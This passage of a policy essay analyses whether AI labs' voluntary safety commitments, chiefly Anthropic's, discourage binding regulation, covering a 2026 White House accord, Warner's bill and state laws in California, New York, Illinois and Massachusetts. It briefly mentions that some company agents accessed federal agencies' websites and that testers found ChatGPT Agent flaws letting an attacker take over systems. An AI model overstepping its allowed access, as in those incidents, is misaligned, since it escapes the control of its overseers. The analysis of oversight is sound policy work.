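The AI accord's structure is similar to the system for checking the accounts of publicly traded American companies, which have internal controls, outside auditors and independent audit committees. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress made much of that system compulsory, created a body to inspect the auditors, and set criminal penalties for executives who knowingly certify false reports. The accord has no equivalent inspectors or penalties.

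Even so, the accord goes further than some earlier promises. It includes an outside auditor, which Anthropic's first RSP did not, and it covers training, so the controls should apply at the stage when several of the summer's incidents occurred. A company with poor safeguards would become considerably safer if it did everything in the accord. But unlike the Seoul commitments, the four layers set no level of risk at which a company must stop. They also give the government no role.

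The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters it was "morally binding". Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) quotes its text as saying that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In 2023, the White House had called its voluntary commitments a first step toward binding obligations. Three years later, after the incidents of the summer, the government said only that a law might make sense eventually. Because the text refers to codifying "these steps", it could also lead lawmakers to base a future law on auditors and board committees.

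Amodei stressed to reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. The page of text they were describing offers little support for Amodei's view. The US AI Safety Institute's director had also called the 2024 testing agreements "just the start", and neither those agreements nor the accord obliged anyone to take a next step.

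Outside observers mostly read the accord as Sacks did. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball wrote that the United States would stick to a self-regulatory framework. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

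### The bill that Ted Cruz blocked

On the morning or early afternoon of the same Tuesday, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sought unanimous consent for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. One objection is enough to stop a bill brought up this way. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) gives the bill's name and identifies Cruz, citing Warner's office, and Roll Call's account of the floor exchange confirms it.

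The bill would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to implement safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

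| | June order | September accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access before release | 30 days, if the developer agrees | Not among the four layers | At least 45 days, compulsory |
| Who examines the model or the safeguards | The government and some infrastructure operators | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | A board within the Commerce Department |
| Enforceable standards | No | No | Yes |

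Warner told the Senate that he had pared the bill down as far as possible, and the 45-day period suggests he meant it. The Trump administration had considered a period twice as long in its own drafts a few months earlier, and a Democrat asking for a compulsory review might have been expected to start higher. Perhaps Warner anchored on the 30 days in the June order, or perhaps he just wanted Republican votes.

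The failed request is weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill. Senators often ask for unanimous consent when they expect an objection, because it forces an opponent to object in public. Warner said every member he had talked to, from either party, thought Congress needed to act, but those members may not have supported his bill. The clearest information from the exchange is the reasons Cruz gave.

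### What officials said about company practice

Cruz objected that Warner's bill would give too much authority to the safety board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the patchwork of state AI laws, presented AI as a race with China, and warned against legislating hastily. But he said he shared concerns about AI safety and was still working on a bill about catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. He didn't argue that the companies were already dealing with the problem, and he showed no sign that voluntary commitments had made him complacent.

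Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, gave an answer much closer to the one critics of Anthropic would predict. Outside the White House, he pushed back on calls for regulation and said Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel". According to Roll Call, he did not commit to any legislation or say what he wanted in a future bill. He promoted the "statement of principles" the companies had agreed to, with its internal controls and internal and external reviews.

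This is the best evidence for premise 3 in the record of that day. Johnson offered the principles when the subject was what Congress would do, though he did not quite say that they made a law unnecessary. As Speaker, he has great influence over which bills the House votes on, so reassuring him could matter more than a large shift in public opinion. His comments also fit premise 2, because he described the principles as coming from the industry as a whole and drew no distinction between Anthropic and the company whose agents had just accessed three federal agencies' websites.

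Trump generalized even more freely. When a reporter asked why tech leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." He also praised the "tremendous self-policing" he was seeing, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*. But in his first answer he cited the executives' character, not anything their companies had done, so he could have said the same if no lab had ever published a safety policy. Vice President JD Vance likewise praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

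Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, was more open to rules, but he suggested starting by convening the companies to work out which "self-imposed regs" they could operate within, possibly with some form of certification. He doubted that one meeting could solve the problem, so the accord had not satisfied him. His approach would still let the companies decide roughly how strict the first draft of any standard should be.

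Other senators drew the opposite conclusion from the same conduct and wanted a law even though they knew about the voluntary measures. In supporting Warner's bill, Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, mentioned both the companies' incidents and the steps some of them had taken in response. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies heading for the biggest share sales in history would really put safety ahead of profit. Hawley published an article that day calling for compulsory testing before deployment on national security grounds.

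Officials sometimes cited company practice when they declined to legislate, but this was far from universal. It was most noticeable among leaders who already had little enthusiasm for regulation. Johnson was already Speaker when the House passed its ten-year block on state AI laws in 2025. Given that record, he probably would have opposed a strict federal law without the accord, though the accord did give him a reason to cite.

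### Whether Anthropic made the difference

Even if the accord reassured Johnson, Anthropic's good reputation may not have. Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman to Trump's supporters, and it would be odd if the president trusted the industry because he admired Anthropic's caution. This makes premise 1 doubtful for this administration, regardless of premise 2.

Anthropic's signature may have mattered more than its reputation. If Amodei had refused to sign, Trump's accord would have lacked the frontier lab best known for warning about catastrophe, and reporters would have asked why. That would have made it harder for Johnson to present the principles as the industry's. This reasoning fits what Malhotra and colleagues found about full participation.

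Refusing would also have been awkward. Amodei has asked for a law on testing and auditing, and he would have been rejecting a promise of an outside auditor because it didn't go far enough. Trump could have replied that Anthropic was the only company unwilling to let anyone check its work. Signing and publicly calling the accord "a start" was a reasonable compromise, but the signed document did not include that qualification. A short statement attached to the accord, naming the law Anthropic wanted next, would have been harder for Sacks to ignore.

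### Other explanations for the lack of a law

The timing counts against the idea that the accord stopped Congress from acting. Disagreements about how far to go had reemerged in the Senate's bipartisan talks by September 11 (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Early on September 29, hours before the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations between Cruz and Klobuchar were at a standstill. Cruz said there was no agreement on the bill and that a committee could consider it only after the election. The accord cannot have caused a breakdown that preceded it, although the labs' earlier promises might have contributed.

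The disputes were partly about substance. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft from Senate negotiators included a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. A senator with no faith in self-governance could like the first two provisions but vote against the bill because it would override state laws.

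Competition with China is another strong candidate. Cruz gave it as a reason in the Senate, and AFP reports that Trump has urged unfettered AI development to outpace China and support an economy that increasingly depends on AI. Warner countered in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that the country could strengthen AI safety without losing the race. Still, an official who believes that rules would give China the lead has a reason to oppose them regardless of how American labs behave.

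Trump's own views may be enough to explain the administration's part. On the morning of September 29, before his lunch with the executives, he promised never to "stifle" a technology that he expects to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. The accord suited a position he already held, so his opposition to regulation more plausibly led him to want the accord than resulted from it.

Lobbying is harder to assess because most of it happens in private. AFP names Huang and Sacks as Trump's advisers on AI, and Huang sat at the president's right at the lunch. Rugaber and colleagues report that Huang and Zuckerberg had played down the danger of runaway AI and emphasized each company's responsibility for the safety of its own products. The accord contains almost the same idea, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is much closer to their position than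 to Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown, but that doesn't prove that either of them influenced the wording.

These explanations can work together. Huang's advice to leave safety to the companies would have sounded worse if none of them had done anything about it. But Trump's views, the rivalry with China and the Senate's disagreements would probably have prevented a federal law in September even without the accord. Voluntary commitments look more like a convenient justification for the lack of a law than the main cause of it. They could still matter a great deal in a closer contest, for example if most senators had agreed on a bill and a few were looking for a reason to wait.

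### What the government learned from testing

Defenders of voluntary testing can argue that it prepares the government to regulate, because it has taught officials things they could hardly have learned from company policies. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, together, could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A regulator with no prior experience would have struggled to find such flaws, and would also have had to convince the company's engineers that it was competent.

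Warner's bill offers some support for this argument. It would place the new board in the Commerce Department, where CAISI has been testing models since 2024, so the board could start with experienced staff and working methods. The board could also use the classified benchmarks in the June order. Without any of this, opponents could say that the government had no idea how to examine a frontier model, and a 45-day deadline would look much less realistic.

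Testing teaches officials only part of what a regulator needs to know. They learn how to find a dangerous capability but not how much danger to accept, because under a voluntary arrangement they never have to approve or reject a release. They also learned less about how labs contain models during development, where several of this summer's failures began. Classified tests and an unpublished framework make it hard for most legislators and outside experts to learn from the government's experience.

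Despite the testing, Cruz objected to giving the Commerce Department so much authority. He may have wanted a different kind of oversight regardless of what CAISI had achieved. CAISI's testers have two years of practice with frontier models, but for now they still need the companies' permission to test them.

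## Transparency laws built on company practice

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois have. All three require large developers to publish safety policies much like those Anthropic and its main rivals already had, and Anthropic came to support all three laws. In these states, binding rules followed voluntary commitments, the opposite of what Anthropic's critics would predict. How much this counts against the critics depends on whether the laws require anything new and whether Anthropic helped pass them.

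### The bill that Newsom vetoed

California's first attempt, *SB 1047*, was much stricter than anything a state has passed since. In its late form, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties, and required annual outside audits from 2026. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. A provision on shutting down dangerous models completely was among the most controversial, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

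Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood in July 2024. In a letter to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that regulation was necessary. But it wanted the state to enforce much less. Companies would have to publish a safety plan, carry it out and be honest about it, but the state would not decide what the plan contained. A company would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor plan had contributed to it. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop a proposed new agency and to give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident.

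Anthropic drew two arguments about regulation from its RSP. It had applied the policy to two product launches and found the burden reasonable, which was a reason to require something similar of everyone. But the first launch had also "uncovered many ambiguities", which Anthropic took as a sign that best practice was too unsettled for the state to enforce. Critics fear this second argument because it uses a lab's voluntary experiment to justify a weaker rule. The argument may still have been correct, since Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times and a law that copied the 2023 version would have become outdated.

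The committee passed an amended bill on August 15. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, said the amendments did not include everything Anthropic wanted but that legislators had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments", according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Six days later, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and its own version. The company believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain and listed several remaining concerns, including the attorney general's power to seek a court order before any harm had occurred.

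The bill passed its final Senate vote by 29 to 9 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*), and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", which is also what critics worry voluntary commitments will do. He did not give as a reason that the companies were already dealing with the problem, as he might have if voluntary commitments had reassured him.

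Newsom also said that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that safety protocols "must be adopted". The closest he came to relying on voluntary cooperation was to mention guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing. The institute had signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI a month earlier, and Anthropic had written in its August letter that California could use the same guidance in its own rules. This links the veto only weakly to voluntary cooperation. A veto message is also a public justification, so it may not give all of his reasons, and much of the industry had lobbied against the bill.

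### What the three laws require

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend a different approach. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their June 2025 report. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes it as "very light-touch". Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must:

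- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new model, summarizing their risk assessments and any role that outside evaluators played;
- send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.

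The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

Legislators weakened SB 53 to satisfy its opponents. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The last amendments were dated September 5, 2025, and Anthropic endorsed the bill three days later. By May 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, so it took in enough to pay the maximum penalty about every eleven minutes. The bad publicity from a violation would probably cost the company more than the fine.

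New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said at the time that the company had no official position, but he worried the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes, and Anthropic then welcomed it. The bill originally required audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* says that provision was "quietly stripped" after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. *Solving The RAISE Act Like a (fictional) New York Detective* points out that developers now only have to describe how they use outside assessors and don't have to share the results with regulators. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

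Illinois restored the audits in SB 315, which its House passed unanimously in late May 2026 with endorsements from Anthropic and OpenAI. The bill has since become law. Large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check that they are following their own safety policies and making the required disclosures, so a company with a weak policy can pass easily. Trade groups still opposed the bill, arguing that certified auditors and accepted safety standards did not yet exist.

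| | SB 1047 | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025 | Became law, 2026 |
| Published safety policy | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Outside audit | Annual | Not required | Not required | Annual |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No | No |
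| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Anthropic's position | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs, August 2024 | Endorsed, September 2025 | Undecided in June 2025, supportive in December | Endorsed by May 2026 |

The source for the Illinois deadline is Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*. If it is right, Anthropic endorsed a time limit in 2026 after telling California legislators in 2024 that the limit was more likely to distract people than help them.

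### Comparing the laws with the RSP

SB 53 required very little of Anthropic that it wasn't already doing. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) said the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The main change was that Anthropic would be accountable to the state for following its published framework and telling the truth about it. It would also have to report incidents and internal risks to officials.

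Illinois was the first American state to require such an audit, but Anthropic had already promised something similar. The October 2024 version of its RSP said the company would commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. So none of the three laws required safeguards much beyond those Anthropic had already promised. Until February 2026, the company's promise to pause went further than anything in the laws.

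When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it warned that without the law, labs could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programs to compete. Five months after the law was signed, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause, and nothing in SB 53 prevented this. Anthropic can even change the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy the law, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

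The laws probably matter more for other companies. Anthropic told Newsom in 2024 that some developers still had no safety policy and that others had been vague about theirs. Such developers now have to write a policy and follow it, although the policy can be undemanding.

California's SB 53 closely resembles Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, down to the 15-day deadline and the exclusion of contractors from whistleblower protection. But it leaves out the rule on liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called "the core of the proposal". In that respect, the law is weaker than one Anthropic had said it would support.

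In 2025 Anthropic also published a model transparency law for legislators. CSIS compared nine frameworks and found that this proposal and the Seoul commitments were the least demanding. It was surprised that Anthropic's proposal had no rules on protecting model weights from theft. SB 53 does require companies to describe how they protect unreleased weights. If California's legislators had simply anchored on Anthropic's proposal, they would probably have kept its liability rule and left out the security requirement. Resistance from other companies and Newsom's earlier veto explain the result better.

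### Opposing other companies

Anthropic has also opposed proposals that would have helped a lab avoid binding rules, most clearly the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025. Amodei criticized the moratorium in a *New York Times* article that June. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the White House was reportedly annoyed with Anthropic for lobbying against its policies.

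Anthropic's opposition probably made little difference, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Senators as far apart as Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley had objected to it, as had Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican in the House, who said she would not vote for "the development of Skynet". A group of 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, had also urged Congress to drop it.

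In April 2026, Anthropic opposed SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported. According to WIRED, the bill would have protected a developer from liability for a catastrophe involving its model if the developer had not caused it intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. This would have been a bad way to codify company practice, since a company could have gained legal protection by publishing documents it wrote itself. Anthropic's 2024 proposal for California would have had the opposite effect, because a poor safety policy would have made a developer more likely to be liable.

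The disagreement in Massachusetts is more revealing because Anthropic wants a rule there that goes beyond its own practice. On July 24, 2026, the state Senate added AI rules to a $575 million economic development package (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). An amendment in *Senate No. 3224* (Massachusetts Senate, 2026) would require large developers to publish a risk report at least every 180 days and undergo an annual audit like the one in Illinois. They would also have to hire outside evaluators to examine their models for every type of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days.

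These evaluators would have access to the company's most capable models and to unredacted documents. They would have to publish their findings, including any disagreement with the company's view of the risk. The company could pay them at market rates, but they could not depend on it financially. OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together (Ryan 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*).

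Anthropic endorses the Senate's AI provisions. It has called them "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", Ryan reports. OpenAI and Google oppose them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI says frequent reviews would delay models that could improve cybersecurity.

Brian Peters, who runs Anthropic's government affairs in North America, defended the endorsement at a company-sponsored event in Boston on September 29, the day Amodei signed the White House accord. According to *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026), he said that AI companies "should not be grading their own homework" and that the government needed the power to act on what evaluators found. Peters was asking for more than the bill contains, because it would not let the state use the findings to halt AI development.

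Anthropic already publishes risk reports every three to six months, so that part of the bill would codify what it does. But its RSP calls for outside review of those reports only in some circumstances, so compulsory evaluations three times a year, with published results, would be a new burden. Anthropic may be more used to outside testing than its rivals and find the burden lighter. That would give it a commercial reason to support the rule, but the rule could still be a good one.

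### How practice becomes law

Supporters of voluntary commitments see laws like SB 53 as the natural outcome of such commitments. In Wildeford's account, one company writes an internal policy, and governments then persuade the rest of the industry to promise something similar. As companies work out how to keep those promises, the methods that work become standard practice. If some companies lag behind, or the practice isn't good enough, legislators make the practice compulsory and can add requirements that no company volunteered for.

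Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, sixteen organizations promised safety frameworks in Seoul in 2024, and California made such frameworks compulsory in 2025 with SB 53. The law requires them to cover capability thresholds, safeguards tied to those thresholds, and internal rules for making sure staff carry out the safeguards. Legislators would have struggled to write these requirements before any company had tried them.

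Voluntary practice can also gain legal force without a new law. Wildeford notes that when courts decide whether a company was negligent, they often consider what similar companies do. Once most labs test whether their models can help someone build biological weapons, a lab that skips the test becomes easier to sue. So even a voluntary policy has some influence over companies that never adopted it, though only after someone has been harmed.

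The same history can also be read pessimistically. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. This suggests that following company practice helps a bill pass but also limits what it can contain. The California and New York bills both lost their audit requirements, and none of the three laws revived SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Legislators may also feel they have dealt with AI once they have passed a law, leaving less political will for a stronger one.

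So far, passing these laws doesn't seem to have much reduced the political will for stricter ones. Illinois added audits after California and New York had dropped them. In Massachusetts, an earlier bill, S. 2630, only called for developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but two months after the Illinois vote the state Senate approved mandatory evaluations. California lawmakers were working on audits again by September 2026, according to PYMNTS. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that backed all three laws, told Transformer that in negotiations over federal legislation, advocates "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books". Anthropic took a similar position in June, when it urged Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

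This evidence is limited because most of the progress came from additional states, and political will varies between legislatures. AI also became more alarming in the meantime, with the restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 and the labs' security incidents that summer. Legislators may have become stricter because the danger was growing, and they might have gone further without a modest law to copy.

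OpenAI's campaign in Massachusetts shows how a modest law can become the upper limit for later ones. The company wants the state to adopt the Illinois approach and says that inconsistent rules just mean "confusion". A year earlier, opponents of audits in California and New York had no American law of this kind to offer as a compromise. Now a company can support annual compliance audits and cite them to argue against deeper evaluations. Anthropic helped create this option by endorsing SB 315, but it has refused to use it.

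### Whether Anthropic's support changed the outcome

Legislators credit Anthropic with more influence over SB 1047 than over any other bill, and its changes made that bill weaker. Wiener said publicly that he had accepted Anthropic's amendments, and he called the company "a world leader on both innovation and safety" when he did so. This supports the critics' view that a good reputation gives a lab influence over how strict a bill is. Wiener may have expected the changes to win Newsom's signature, but Newsom vetoed the bill.

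Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 came too late to explain the votes in the legislature. The state Senate had already passed an earlier version by 37 to 0, and an Assembly committee had approved it by 10 to 0. The main obstacle was Newsom's signature. Support from a San Francisco AI company may have made it easier for him to sign a bill that several trade groups opposed. But he had commissioned the report the bill was based on, so vetoing it would have been awkward.

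Anthropic had even less to do with the RAISE Act's passage, since New York's legislature approved the stronger version before the company had taken a position. In Illinois, the vote was unanimous and OpenAI also endorsed the bill. Anthropic's endorsement may have shown legislators that the audits were workable, but OpenAI's may have done the same, and it was probably more persuasive because OpenAI had just backed SB 3444.

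In Massachusetts, Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, came closest to saying that companies' advocacy had helped. When he explained the bill at the Boston event, he cited public calls from some leading AI companies for more unified safeguards, according to Moberg. He did not single out Anthropic, which had paid for the event. His main reason for acting was that "the federal government is not doing anything", and he did not suggest that voluntary commitments had made a law less urgent.

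Anthropic's support has a better chance of being decisive in Massachusetts than anywhere else, because two of its largest rivals are on the other side. *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) reports that the company's employees have also given money to candidates and political committees in the state. But the House passed its version of the package without any AI provisions, and Governor Maura Healey had left them out of her original proposal. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that negotiators from the two chambers were still trying to agree on a final text in early December. If they don't finish by January 5, the bill dies. A dispute over another part of the package could cause that, in which case the bill's failure would be little evidence of how much influence Anthropic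 has.

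## Whether saying that voluntary commitments are not enough answers the worry

Anthropic can answer the charge that its promises make a law look unnecessary by noting that it has told governments for years that such promises are not enough. If officials relax anyway, the company can say that they ignored its advice.

### What Anthropic has said

At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, six weeks after Anthropic published its RSP, Amodei said such policies were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". In October 2024, the company's essay *The Case for Targeted Regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months. It also said the public had no way to check whether any AI company was following its own policy. Amodei later called the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for federal transparency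 standards, according to OODA Loop. The eighteen months ended in April 2026 without a federal law.

Anthropic's language became stronger in June 2026. Co-founder Jack Clark compared AI development to driving a car, telling CNN, "all I have is a gas pedal. I don't have a brake pedal" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). That month Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation" and that government should be able to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that the company's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

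On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. He called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

Anthropic has consistently said that a law is needed, but it has been inconsistent about how much the law should do. In the June essay, Amodei wrote that measures such as transparency laws "are not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". By then, California and New York had passed transparency laws. Calling the RSP a prototype implied that legislators should go beyond voluntary policies, but also that they should start from one.

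### The reply as an argument

The reply can be set out in four steps:

1. Anthropic tells policymakers that voluntary commitments, including its own, are not enough.
2. Officials who find those commitments reassuring do so because they trust Anthropic.
3. Anyone who trusts Anthropic's promises has the same reason to trust its warning about them.
4. So officials cannot reasonably conclude from Anthropic's promises that a law is unnecessary.

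This is a good argument against anyone who takes the company at its word. But step 2 is weak, because officials can be reassured without trusting Anthropic. They may notice that every large lab has a safety policy, that the government tests new models, and that no catastrophe has happened yet, all of which remain true despite Anthropic's warning.

The conclusion also covers only what officials can *reasonably* believe. A lab can legitimize self-governance just as effectively if officials misunderstand its warning, aren't listening, or want an excuse not to regulate. Even officials who accept the warning may decide to rely on voluntary commitments for another two years.

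### What listeners have made of it

The closest experimental test is Kim and colleagues' Coca-Cola study, in which the company's pledges did not cancel the effect of its position on a bill. That is mildly encouraging for Anthropic, although officials might respond differently from the study's participants.

The reaction in Washington was less encouraging. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that the day after the September essay, Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics. He attributed the warnings about AI to unnamed "negative forces".

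A White House official quoted in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) said that if the companies thought the situation was so dire, "they have every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". The official was using the companies' warning as an argument for self-governance, since people who are this worried should restrain themselves. Anthropic usually answers that slowing down alone only helps less careful rivals. But it chose to delay its next model in November, less than six months after Clark had said there was no brake pedal, so the official could fairly claim to have been right that the companies were able to slow down.

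Other listeners judge Anthropic by its conduct. In *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Scripps News reported the company's warnings alongside a finding that it was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that he wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares. An official could find the same conduct reassuring, because a company that really expected disaster would presumably not be going public.

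Karpf's reaction also shows how little a disclaimer can achieve. He has analyzed tech executives' manifestos for years, yet he read an essay that asks governments to impose a rule and still concluded that Amodei thinks we should trust the industry to regulate itself. He knows that Amodei has consistently called for regulation, but discounts this because he thinks Amodei supports only rules that give Anthropic an advantage.

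Candor might even make the problem worse, because people tend to trust a speaker who admits a weakness. Karpf is a partial example, since he thinks Amodei believes what he writes but says he can't say the same of Altman or Musk. He still wasn't willing to rely on Amodei, though, and there is no evidence that Anthropic's warnings have made officials more willing to rely on its promises.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

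Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and it binds nobody. It can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. A pilot who reports a failed engine doesn't have to prove sincerity to the control tower. Anthropic and the government both want to avoid a catastrophe, but they may disagree about who should pay for safety and which companies a rule should burden, so officials have reason to want more than a statement from the company.

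A costly signal is an act that is credible because it would be too expensive for someone insincere. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $100 million to a lab. If an essay costs $1 million in executives' time, careful and careless labs will both publish one, so the essay won't help officials tell them apart. But an outside inspection might cost a careful lab $50 million and a careless one $300 million, because the inspectors would find more to fix. Only the careful lab would gain by agreeing to the inspection.

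The example also shows why Anthropic's support for regulation is hard to interpret. The inspection costs the careful lab much less than it costs its rival, so making it compulsory would give the careful lab a commercial advantage. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that the company needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast. A lab could support the same bill to protect the public or to burden its rivals. Support for a rule that hurt Anthropic more than its rivals would settle the question of motive, but clear examples are hard to find. A speed limit on AI development, which Amodei proposed in November, comes closest if Anthropic is in the lead, though it might also protect that lead.

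Anthropic's main acts can be sorted roughly from cheapest to most costly:

| Act | Date | Cost to Anthropic | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays and speeches | 2023 to 2026 | Executives' time and some political hostility | Little by itself |
| Endorsing California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Small, because the bill mostly matched its practice | It wants its own practice made compulsory |
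| Donating to Public First Action | February 2026 | $20 million | It will pay to help supporters of AI safety rules |
| Endorsing outside evaluations in Massachusetts | 2026 | A new burden if the bill passes, perhaps lighter than its rivals' | It accepts a rule that exceeds its own practice |
| Admitting embedded evaluators | Promised in September 2026, began in October | Less secrecy and a risk of unwelcome findings | It accepts outside scrutiny, on terms it can change |

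The donation is large for a political group but small for Anthropic. At the company's May 2026 rate, $20 million was less than four hours of revenue. The recipient is more informative than the amount, since a company that hoped to avoid regulation would be foolish to fund people who want more of it. In June, Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on model testing and job losses. He called these "first steps to signal our seriousness" but didn't name a sum. Anthropic employees gave $64,000 or more to Massachusetts campaigns, but that was their own money, so it is weaker evidence about the company.

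Critics argue that Anthropic's lobbying undercuts its statements that voluntary commitments are not enough. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, on a forum for the effective altruism movement, summarizes a post accusing the company of lobbying to weaken strong rules in the European Union, California and New York while presenting itself as a supporter of oversight. Anthropic's 2024 letters on SB 1047 partly support the charge because they asked for weaker enforcement, but the company made that request openly and gave reasons.

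Outsiders also can't always tell whether Anthropic made a sacrifice voluntarily, and a forced sacrifice is weak evidence of what a company wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the company sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

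### Evaluators inside the company

The embedded evaluators are the best test of the reply, because Anthropic adopted them and asked for a law requiring them at the same time. Their job is to check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them.

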